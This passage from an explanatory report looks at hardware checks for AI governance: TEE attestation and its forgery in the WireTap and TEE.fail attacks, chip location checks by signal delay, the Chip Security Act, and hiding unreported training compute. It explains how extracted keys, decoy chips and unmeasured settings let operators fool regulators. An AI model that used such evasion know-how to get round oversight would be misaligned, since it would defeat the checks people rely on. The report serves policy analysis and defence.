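The regulator depends heavily on the manufacturer. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows either the signing key or the secret used to derive it. According to Gloria Z, anyone who has a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports about any software without having the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on vendors from one country.

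### Shielding, measurement and custody

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at a blockchain company that uses TEEs, separates three claims that people tend to confuse. The first is that the hardware shields the work from whoever runs the machine. The second is that a particular piece of software started. The third is that the device is in safe custody, meaning a known party holds it and protects it from tampering.

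Standard attestation gives evidence about whether a machine is shielded and what software it runs, but not about who has custody of it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes it as certifying what code is running but not where, and gives an example from Google's cloud service. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a server. An engineer could run that firmware on an Intel machine in a basement, and the attestation would look exactly like one from a Google data centre.

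This gap can undermine the other two claims. If the person holding the chip can physically break its shielding, they can read the secrets inside. On some chips these include the key that signs the reports, which would let them sign a report naming any software.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers published the WireTap attack on 30 September 2025. It affected an older generation of Intel servers using SGX, a TEE that protects individual programs. The researchers obtained a signing key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted, and used it to forge reports that passed Intel's own verification software. According to the essay, this took under 45 minutes.

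The researchers tried the attack on four blockchain networks. Secret Network keeps the data in its smart contracts private by sharing a secret among approved machines. The researchers joined its test network with a forged attestation report and received that secret. SecurityWeek reported that on Crust, which pays people to store files, the researchers could fake the proof that a machine was storing the files.

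On 28 October, members of the same group published *TEE.fail*, which extended the attack to newer servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues did it for under $1,000 and judged it within reach of hobbyists. Their forged reports passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate", even though one contained nonsensical measurements, according to the essay. The rating shows that a machine has the latest security fixes. The machine they attacked had them, but they did not cover this weakness.

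The researchers also passed off the attestation of an Nvidia graphics processor in a different computer as their own. They could then run AI software, including an interface to a language model, without any TEE protection and still pass Nvidia's check. This attack affects attested inference, the proposal to let only approved models with approved filters answer users. A regulator relying on such a check could have accepted a report from one machine while another, unprotected machine answered users.

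The results for AMD were narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected AMD virtual machine, which shows that the shielding failed, but the forged attestations came from Intel's system.

These were demonstrations, some on test systems, but the services involved handle real money. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, processes millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could profit from advance knowledge of other people's trades without being caught.

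A stolen key can impersonate only one chip because, as Sakurai points out, the manufacturer's certificate ties each signing key to one chip's identity. If a company had to account for 1,000 separate chips, reports signed with one stolen key would all carry the same identity, and a regulator who compared them would notice. A network that accepts any genuine chip doesn't have this protection, since one key is enough to get in.

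Intel has indicated that no firmware update can fix the underlying weakness, so affected servers will have it for as long as they are in use. Chuang and colleagues trace it to a design compromise. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger memory protections, but designers gave these up to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Large AI models need a lot of memory, so returning to the older design would be impractical for them.

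### A promise the vendors never made

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel repeated in a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that physical attacks of this kind were out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, explains that the design assumes whoever hosts the hardware will not attack it physically. It concludes that the new attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks.

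The vendors are right that they never promised to stop these physical attacks, but users still have to judge how much that exclusion matters. It is more worrying if a hobbyist could exploit it than if only a well-funded laboratory could. Some TEE projects had reassured users that physical attacks needed a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment, but the researchers showed that they can be done with less.

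Another reply is that physical security also protects the machines. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric entry checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to get equipment past all this, install it on a working machine and recover the data, and several people would probably know about it. Rezabek and colleagues add that a cloud company caught attacking its own customers would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

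This is a good answer for a bank that rents machines from a cloud company with no interest in the bank's accounts. Chuang and colleagues reply that many users adopted TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Several blockchain networks let anyone join by presenting a valid attestation, so someone with a reason to cheat could be running the machine at home.

AI oversight can have the same problem inside a well-guarded building. If an AI company runs its own data centre, the guards work for the company that the regulator is checking. Getting past them would cost an outsider much more than the equipment, but the operator already has access. The equipment could be most of the operator's cost, and under $1,000 is very little compared with the value of a forbidden training run. Gloria Z considers this kind of key extraction fairly easy for the parties to an international treaty, who would have physical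 access to their own chips and the resources of a state.

### What the fingerprint leaves out

A report can also mislead even when the chip, its key and its custody are sound, because a measurement covers only what the designers chose to include. Settings left out of the measurement may change what the software does.

WhatsApp's private AI processing is a well-documented example. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. But features such as message summaries need a language model that runs on Meta's servers. Meta therefore processes the messages inside TEEs made by AMD and Nvidia. Meta (2025) explained that the user's device checks the server's attestation while setting up the connection. The app refuses to connect if the check fails.

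Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. Six consultants examined it in February 2025 and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a settings file that the system loaded after taking the fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used the file to run malicious code that copied users' messages, and the attestation would still have been valid. The fingerprint also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, which gave an insider another way to reach the messages.

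Let x be everything the chip measures and y everything else that affects the software. Its behaviour is B(x, y), but the report contains only H(x). If y₁ is a harmless setting and y₂ is a malicious one, then

H(x) is the same in both cases, while B(x, y₁) ≠ B(x, y₂).

The phone gets the same measurement either way, so no rule for reading the measurement can distinguish the two. Designers can include y in the measurement or restrict it to safe values. Meta did both. It changed the start-up process so that tampering with the hardware tables would alter the measurement, and it limited the settings file to safe characters and blocked dangerous settings.

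The audit also found problems with how the app read the attestation reports. At the time, nothing in a report showed that it was new, so someone who compromised one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely. The app accepted what the firmware reported about its security fixes without checking it against AMD's certificate. Nothing tied a report to Meta's own machines, either. heise online's *Writing Help* points out that an attacker could have used a compromised AMD processor from elsewhere to impersonate the system.

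Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly, and left eight less serious ones unfixed. The full audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025), found no indication that Meta could see users' data during processing. The case therefore shows how easily designers can leave something out of a measurement, but it is not evidence of a leak. Trail of Bits expects other systems to repeat these mistakes.

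Even if a measurement covered all the software, somebody would still have to work out what that software does. Outsiders could not rebuild WhatsApp's protected software from public source code, which Hess and colleagues rated a high-severity issue. Researchers could tell from a matching fingerprint that Meta was running the version it had registered, but they couldn't easily confirm what that version did. AI companies also want to keep much of their code secret, so a regulator could have the same difficulty.

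Gloria Z warns that if a company fingerprints a model's weights carelessly, for example too early in the loading process, two models with very different properties could share a fingerprint. Software can also change after start-up if someone compromises the operating system. An attestation report covers only the protected machine that sent it, so it doesn't reveal unrecorded computing on the same server.

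### A broken enforcer or a false input?

Suppose the regulator's computer issues a weekly licence to any machine whose attestation shows that it is running the approved filter. If a company extracts a signing key and forges a report, the computer will issue the licence, applying its rule correctly to a false input.

But the TEE is also an enforcer. Its rule is to sign a measurement only if that software actually started, and its operator is not supposed to be able to make it do otherwise. When the company extracts the key, it breaks this enforcer and can then feed false measurements to another machine that relies on the TEE's signature.

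Blockchains already use this arrangement. The company Automata has deployed smart contracts on 11 blockchains to check Intel attestations, and other projects use these contracts to decide which machines to trust. The TEE.fail researchers got a forged report past Automata's contract on a test network. The contract worked as intended, because the report's signature was valid.

Attestation can also fail without a broken chip. The researchers borrowed a true report that another computer's Nvidia graphics processor had signed about itself, and misleadingly presented it as evidence about a different machine. In WhatsApp's case, the chip would have measured exactly what its designers specified, but the specification was faulty.

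Seeing the problem as a false input rather than a broken enforcer suggests looking for evidence that the operator can't forge with the same key, such as an independent list of machines and their locations. A broken enforcer would suggest waiting for better chips, but that would not help with servers already in use.

Extra evidence has to arrive before the enforcer does anything irreversible. Controlled deployment is a proposal to encrypt a model so that only approved devices can run it. A forged report might cause such a system to release the decryption key. The company could then copy the model and run it without the filter, and revoking the machine's approval the next day would not remove the copy. Secret Network's test system released its shared secret in much the same way.

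### Who vouches for the machine?

The main response to the attacks has been to add the missing evidence of who holds the chip. In Sakurai's scheme, an organization signs a certificate listing the unique identity of each chip it holds. A remote party checks the attestation, then checks that the chip's identity is on the certificate. A report from a machine the organization doesn't hold would fail the second check, which takes about 5 milliseconds.

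Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, acknowledge that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. The scheme has no built-in way to cancel a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years unless the issuer chooses otherwise. If an owner sold a server two years into that period, the endorsement could go on naming the old owner for another three. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. They also recommend resetting a chip when it changes hands, which gives it a new identity and makes old endorsements useless, but somebody has to remember to reset it.

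Rezabek and colleagues use a second security chip, which the cloud company vouches for, to show that a protected machine is in the company's data centre. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that includes several blockchain projects, instead keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members send people to see where the hardware is. Meta responded to Trail of Bits by publishing the identities of its authorized machines in an outside log.

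| Scheme | Who vouches for custody | Main limitation | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's keys for cloud providers | Cloud company registered with AMD | AMD chips only; not clearly open to other organizations | Existing AMD feature |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | Owner, or someone signing for the owner | Intel chips only; can't cancel one endorsement directly | Draft specification and open-source tools in July 2026 |
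| TEE Anchor | Any organization with its own signing key | Assumes the organization's machines are physically secure | Prototype in September 2026 |
| Second security chip | Cloud company | Attackers can target the second chip as well | Prototype on Google's cloud in 2025 |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organizations and their witnesses | People have to check each processor | Only the human-witness level in operation in 2026 |
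| Meta's published list | Meta | Meta vouches for its own machines | In use |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compared the large cloud companies and found that their offerings differed. Microsoft's service included a signed statement that a machine was in its cloud, but the chip's main measurement covered Microsoft's own software layer, and customers couldn't confirm that this layer matched the published source code. Amazon's Nitro service covered both custody and software in one signed report, but it did not encrypt memory, so it offered no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access. Google's standard Intel and AMD virtual machines had no custody statement, though Google was reportedly working on one.

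Blockchain networks responded by limiting who could join. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards. Secret Network lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join automatically, while others must be on an approved list or be voted in. One reader asked whether the essay's conclusion was that "we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS", the three big cloud services. The author replied that these companies close the custody gap for now, and hoped that endorsements would eventually let many other hosts do the same.

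All of these schemes require trusting an additional party. That is reasonable if the party has no stake in the result, but a custody statement gives little assurance if the party under suspicion signs it. An AI company could truthfully certify that a chip is in its own guarded building and then extract the key there. Locating the chip by signal delay wouldn't reveal the extraction, since the chip would be where the company said it was.

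*Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore recommends that a neutral third party host the machines used for checking, so that a developer can't forge the results and a rival can't steal the developer's secrets. It suggests cloud companies if they qualify as neutral, which may be hard to establish because some of them, such as Google, also develop frontier AI models. Another option is to leave the machines with the developer but make tampering visible. Hess and colleagues recommended tamper-evident protection and custody records for Meta's servers, but someone independent would have to inspect the seals and records.

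Using several hosts spreads the risk, but how well it works depends on what needs protection. Suppose N hosts repeat the same calculation, and each has an independent probability p of being corrupt. If one honest host is enough to expose a false result, cheating goes unnoticed only when all N are corrupt. If each host holds the same secret, one corrupt host is enough to leak it. The probabilities are

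undetected false result: pᴺ

leaked secret: 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.05 and five hosts, the chance of an undetected false result is about 3 in 10 million, but the chance of a leak is about 23%. If every host needed a copy of a company's model, a regulator using several hosts to check the company's calculations would therefore increase the risk of a leak. The hosts also may not be independent. The essay warns that a government with authority over all of them could secretly order them to cooperate. It notes that in 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand.

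## Can hardware show where AI chips are and account for all their work?

A custody statement relies on someone's word about where a chip is, but signal timing can provide separate evidence. No message travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer one limits how far away it can be. US officials could use this evidence now, because smugglers keep evading the country's restrictions, in place since 2022, on exporting the most advanced US AI chips to China. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published in October 2026, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

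Any limit on training AI models would depend on the same information, since a rule built into registered chips does not restrict chips that have dropped off the register. The limit would also depend on knowing what all the registered chips are doing, which is harder to find out.

### Distance from delay

The method uses trusted servers in known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. If the reply arrives after t seconds, the signal has covered the distance twice in that time, so

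distance ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. It might be in the next building, on a slow connection.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The Chinese province closest to Kuala Lumpur is the island of Hainan, roughly 1,900 km away. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets the chip's reply within 12 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,800 km, so it cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of landmarks in data centres around the world. Each reply puts the chip inside a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

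Whoever holds the chip can delay a reply to make it seem farther away, but nobody can use timing to make it seem nearer, because nobody can sign the random number before it arrives. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could mean a distant chip, a congested network or a deliberate pause. The method suits an owner who wants to prove that a chip is where it should be, but it is a poor way to find a chip whose holder is hiding it.

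The limit is loose because real signals are slower than light in empty space. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, cables don't run straight, and routers add delays. A regulator can get a tighter estimate by assuming the usual speed of internet traffic, but the chip is then no longer guaranteed to be within the estimated distance. If ordinary traffic covers 130,000 km per second, a reply after 14 milliseconds suggests the chip is 910 km away, but on a direct private line it could be 1,400 km away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a capable adversary could use such lines to reply faster than expected.

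IAPS estimates that delay-based methods can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but IAPS notes that faking its signals costs about $200 and that they may not reach chips inside a data centre. For export controls, it is often enough to know which country a chip is in, so a rough location that is hard to fake is more useful than a precise GPS reading.

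### What the measurement takes on trust

The calculation gives the distance to whatever device signed the reply. If someone has extracted the chip's key, as researchers have done with server processors, that device may be a decoy. The decoy could reply from the approved data centre while the chip is in another country, and the measured delay would still be accurate.

The landmarks' operators also have to be honest. An operator could record a 40-millisecond reply as 10 milliseconds, which would shrink the limit from 6,000 km to 1,500 km. An operator could also misreport the landmark's location, which would move the circle.

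The regulator then has to compare the result with the intended location on file, which somebody has to have supplied. If a shell company declares that its chips will stay in Malaysia and keeps them there for the first month, every check that month will match the file. Conversely, a company that lawfully sells its chips to a buyer in another country will look like a smuggler if nobody updates the record.

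A chip also has to be running to respond to a delay check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that these checks give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse before installation. According to Transformer, investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. A chip's failure to respond may therefore be the first sign of smuggling, but it could also mean that a data centre is opening late.

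Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. Companies rent out chips over the internet, so an engineer in Beijing can train a model on a machine in Malaysia. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location "is only meaningful in context". US regulators have begun to address remote use separately. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that requires overseas data centres to have a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 points under the measure used in US chip rules, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Applying the rule requires knowing who the customers are and who owns them, which signal timing can't show.

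### CSET's assessment

The most thorough review of these methods so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods included inventory software, geolocation, and inspections in person, by mail and by video. The geolocation methods used satellite signals, the networks a chip connects to, or signal delay, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

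Only in-person inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise said the other methods all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. As an example of the security problem, IAPS warns that a company could stage a video inspection or generate the footage with AI.

Feldgoise and colleagues compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In-person inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. This is a strong result about the methods' relative value, but signal delay could still miss most smuggled chips.

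CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Earlier estimates from IAPS vary. In 2024 it expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The real figure might be lower, because a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers. Even the highest estimate equals the price of about 400 smuggled chips a year, at around $30,000 each. That estimate doesn't include the investigators needed to follow up each alert, and Transformer describes the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, as extremely short of resources.

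CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose their own method at first, and decide later whether to require a particular one. To address problems of trust, it also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. CSET says a third party certified by BIS should run the landmarks, because a chip company would have a conflict of interest, and inspectors should visit in person to investigate leads.

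CSET expects such a system to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes some of them, citing another outlet's account. The precision is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so a regulator can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and the method doesn't identify remote users. According to the same account, an opponent with enough resources could also fake an approved location.

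*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly rates signal delay as highly feasible but fairly imprecise, and estimates that it is two to four years away. It adds that strong flexHEGs, the sealed guarantee processors proposed for AI chips, would make location checks unnecessary because regulators could trust a chip to obey the rules wherever it was. Until such devices exist, location checks partly make up for current chips' lack of tamper resistance.

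### Recognizing a chip by its physical quirks

One way to deal with decoys is to identify the chip by something other than its key. Two chips of the same design differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes measuring these differences before a chip is sold and testing for them again at each location check.

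The test makes different parts of the chip race thousands of times to update a shared counter. The order in which they update it depends partly on the individual chip, so it serves as the chip's fingerprint. (The measurement in an attestation report is also called a fingerprint, but it identifies software.) The landmark sends a different seed (starting number) each time, which changes the races, so an old answer can't be reused.

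Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented online. They ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. Using eight runs from each set as the reference, they matched the remaining runs to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and kept the better match, they were right every time.

A perfect score on so few chips doesn't rule out errors. The 95% confidence interval for the paired test goes down to 98.5%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 wrong results in every round of checks on 100,000 chips. Telling 100,000 chips apart is also harder than telling 24 apart, and Tee and Happel expect to need more measurements of each chip to do it. They haven't established that a fingerprint survives temperature changes, years of use or the air freight journey any exported chip would have to make.

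Timing may be a bigger obstacle. Each run of the test took about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total to find the travel time. A chip holder who made the test run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide another 4,350 km. To keep the error below 500 km, the landmark would have to predict the running time to within about 0.1%. Tee and Happel recognize that the scheme fails if someone can speed up the test or simulate the chip quickly enough, and they want other researchers to try.

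The fingerprints would remove the dependence on a key inside the chip, but the regulator would have to trust a register of seeds and results instead. If every check uses up one seed, daily checks for five years need about 1,800 seeds. With eight reference runs per seed, the manufacturer would spend nearly 12 hours measuring each chip. Somebody would then have to keep the register secret, since a thief who had it could answer the checks without the chip.

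### False declarations about real chips

Known smuggling cases show which statements about chips tend to be false. Feldgoise told Tavenner that US indictments and investigative journalism had revealed more than ten schemes. That is a minimum, and nobody knows what share of all smuggling these schemes represent.

The false statement is often about the chips' destination. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a distributor or shell company, relabel them and send them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over evidence that chips were going from there to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

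C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. A delay check could have exposed these chips once someone switched them on and connected them, if the keys were still in the right chips.

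Sometimes the buyer's name conceals who will use the chips. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about the six months to January 2026. The sellers were companies without the proper credentials, and the chips were part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The total is far below the estimate of 450,000 because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named.

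Ownership can be just as hard to establish. C4ADS examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that two of Nvidia's customers in California were Chinese-owned. If those customers keep their chips in California, the chips will pass a location check. Chinese ownership doesn't prove smuggling, but it matters to a regulator who wants to know who controls the chips, and the regulator can't learn it from the chips themselves.

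Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspectors must arrive at random or with very little notice, because a company that knows the date can move the evidence first. The inspector's report would then be misleading even if it accurately described what the inspector saw.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on where exported AI chips end up. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act is likely to become law, but as of 4 December it hadn't.

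The act would leave the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Rehman quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

The bill's supporters include people who rarely agree on technology policy. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises it for letting companies choose how to comply, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren also backs it. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, had already recommended software that would let owners prove their chips were not in China. *The Chip Security Act*, from the AI safety group CAIS Action Fund, argues that tracking would allow more exports. Without tracking, the government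 must choose between blocking sales to whole regions and accepting that some of the chips will reach China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In an earlier letter, industry groups complained of the burden and asked for a full technical review first. Opponents also fear that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips and buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei. China's government objects for different reasons. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its response in July, when the three bills first moved towards the defence package.

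Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account undercuts the claim of infeasibility, but it is one participant's recollection. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

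Nvidia has since taken a partial step on its own, announcing on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free. Voltgrid News reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia gave no starting date and no total from which to calculate a percentage. The announcement supports Foster's account that tracking is possible for customers who cooperate, but it is weaker evidence that tracking works against people who don't.

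The act would provide location data but no automatic enforcement. CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause under which nobody may read the act as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a chip in the wrong country would keep working while people decided what to do. Companies would decide first, since they would receive the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion. CAIS Action Fund presents this as a privacy protection, but on the same page it quotes a White House adviser's remark that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". CSET's proposal for an independent operator addresses that problem better.

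Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would act as a hardware gate, verifying the licence before the chip could connect. An outdated address or a congested network could then stop an honest company's chips, whereas under the current bill it might lead to a phone call.

### The work that nobody reports

Suppose the location system works and a regulator knows that a company has 10,000 chips in one building. The company sends attested reports on its training jobs, and every report is true. The regulator still can't tell whether the company has reported every job, because a true report about one chip's work doesn't show what the other chips did.

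Coverage of the company's work has to be very high before this stops mattering. Say the company leaves out 1% of its chips. If N is the number of chips, f the fraction left out, s the speed of each chip and L the size of the hidden job, the job takes

L / (f × N × s) seconds.

With 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hidden 1% is 100 chips, which together perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. At full speed, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Real training often runs at around 40% of a chip's peak speed, which would stretch the job to about 290 days.

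Whether 99% coverage is good enough therefore depends on the limit. A rule against training runs above 10²⁶ operations would be fairly safe here, because the same 100 chips would need more than 30 years to get there. A company with a million chips could do it in 116 days with a hidden 1%. So could the recipient of a single smuggled shipment of 10,000, the upper end of the range that Grunewald described. (All of this takes the number of operations as a fair measure of danger, which is itself open to dispute.)

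Fewer missing chips and a higher limit both lengthen the time a cheater needs, which gives investigators a better chance of catching them. But a regulator can't calculate f from the reports it receives, so it needs another way to find out how much work there is to report.

### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had the same problem with uranium and plutonium. Under the agreements that most countries signed in the 1970s and 1980s, a state declared its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors checked that the material was still there and in peaceful use. The agency was supposed to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, but it spent nearly all its effort on declared material.

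Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine reason to enter. Those inspectors had accounted for the declared material but learned almost nothing about the rest.

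The agency responded by looking for undeclared material. It began collecting dust samples, which can reveal traces of enrichment, and making more use of satellite pictures and information from governments. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can choose whether to accept. States that accept it also report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

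An AI agreement would need a similar second effort. Aarne and Petrie's plan for international rules already includes inspections and intelligence work to find unregistered chips. Chip factories would be the equivalent of uranium mines, and they are easier to monitor because there are so few of them. Computing is harder to monitor in other ways. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas a finished training run leaves only files, which the company can delete or move abroad. Weapons-grade uranium also has few innocent uses, while the chips used to train a forbidden model can also run weather forecasts.

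The IAEA's experience also shows the limits of careful bookkeeping. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors there can't rely on weighing alone, so they also use cameras, seals and checks on the plant's design. A 1% error in accounting for a large data centre's work would similarly leave a significant amount of computing unaccounted for.

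### Power, network traffic and recomputation

Researchers have proposed several ways to check for unreported computing without relying on the chips' own reports. One is to measure electricity use. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling, as much as several thousand homes. A secret data centre of that size would be difficult to hide from a power company, but electricity use is a poor clue to secret work inside a declared data centre. One hundred hidden chips would draw 70 kilowatts, and the cooling system's consumption could change by more than that on a warm afternoon.

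An inspector could use network traffic to tell what kind of work chips are doing without reading the data, even if the company encrypts it. When many chips train one model together, they exchange large amounts of data in a regular rhythm, while chips answering users' questions mostly send short messages at irregular times. The inspector has to measure in the right place, because a hundred chips fit into about 13 ordinary servers, and a company could connect those to one another without using the monitored cables. Training methods that need less communication would also make the pattern fainter.

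The third approach is to repeat some of the work. During training, the company saves copies of the model at intervals and a record of the data it used in between. The inspector picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved copy, runs the same data and checks that the result matches the next copy. Small differences are normal because chips can add numbers in a different order, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference to accept. If 1% of the intervals are false, repeating 300 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. The inspector also needs access to the model and its data, which companies guard closely, so the work would have to happen somewhere that both sides trust.

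Recomputation tests only the records the company hands over. If the hidden 100 chips have no records, the inspector could repeat every declared interval and get a perfect match each time. To find the missing work, the inspector has to compare the declared total with the most the building's chips could have done. At full speed, 10,000 chips perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. If the company declares 40% of that, the chips may have run at a normal 40% efficiency, or at 41% with some work left out. That one-point difference is 8.6 × 10²³ operations, which is most of the hidden job.

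Repeating the work can narrow this gap, because it shows how long each interval should take on the same equipment. If the company reports 40 days for a job that should have taken 30, it must account for the extra ten. The comparison still depends on knowing how many chips are in the building. If an inspector believes there are 10,000 and there are really 10,100, the comparison won't reveal the extra 100.

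## Can safety tests and audits serve as inputs to an automatic gate?

Even if inspectors could account for every chip and every job, they would know only how much computing went into a model. Finding out whether the model is dangerous requires testing it. An automatic gate could hold the only key to an encrypted model and release the key when it receives a passing score on a safety test. No official could then waive the test at the company's urging or hold up a model that had passed.

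A gate that relies on safety tests takes a score as its input, and the score is usually only as reliable as whoever reports it. A company that tests its own model can report any score it likes. An outside tester needs access to the model and might copy it. If the company sees the tester's questions, it could train the model on the answers.

### Signing a test score

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-stage design that runs the test inside a TEE, the protected part of a processor, so that neither side has to show the other anything.

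1. **Preparation.** This stage is optional. The developer sends an encrypted model to a TEE, which makes a smaller, compressed copy and signs a statement that the copy came from that model.
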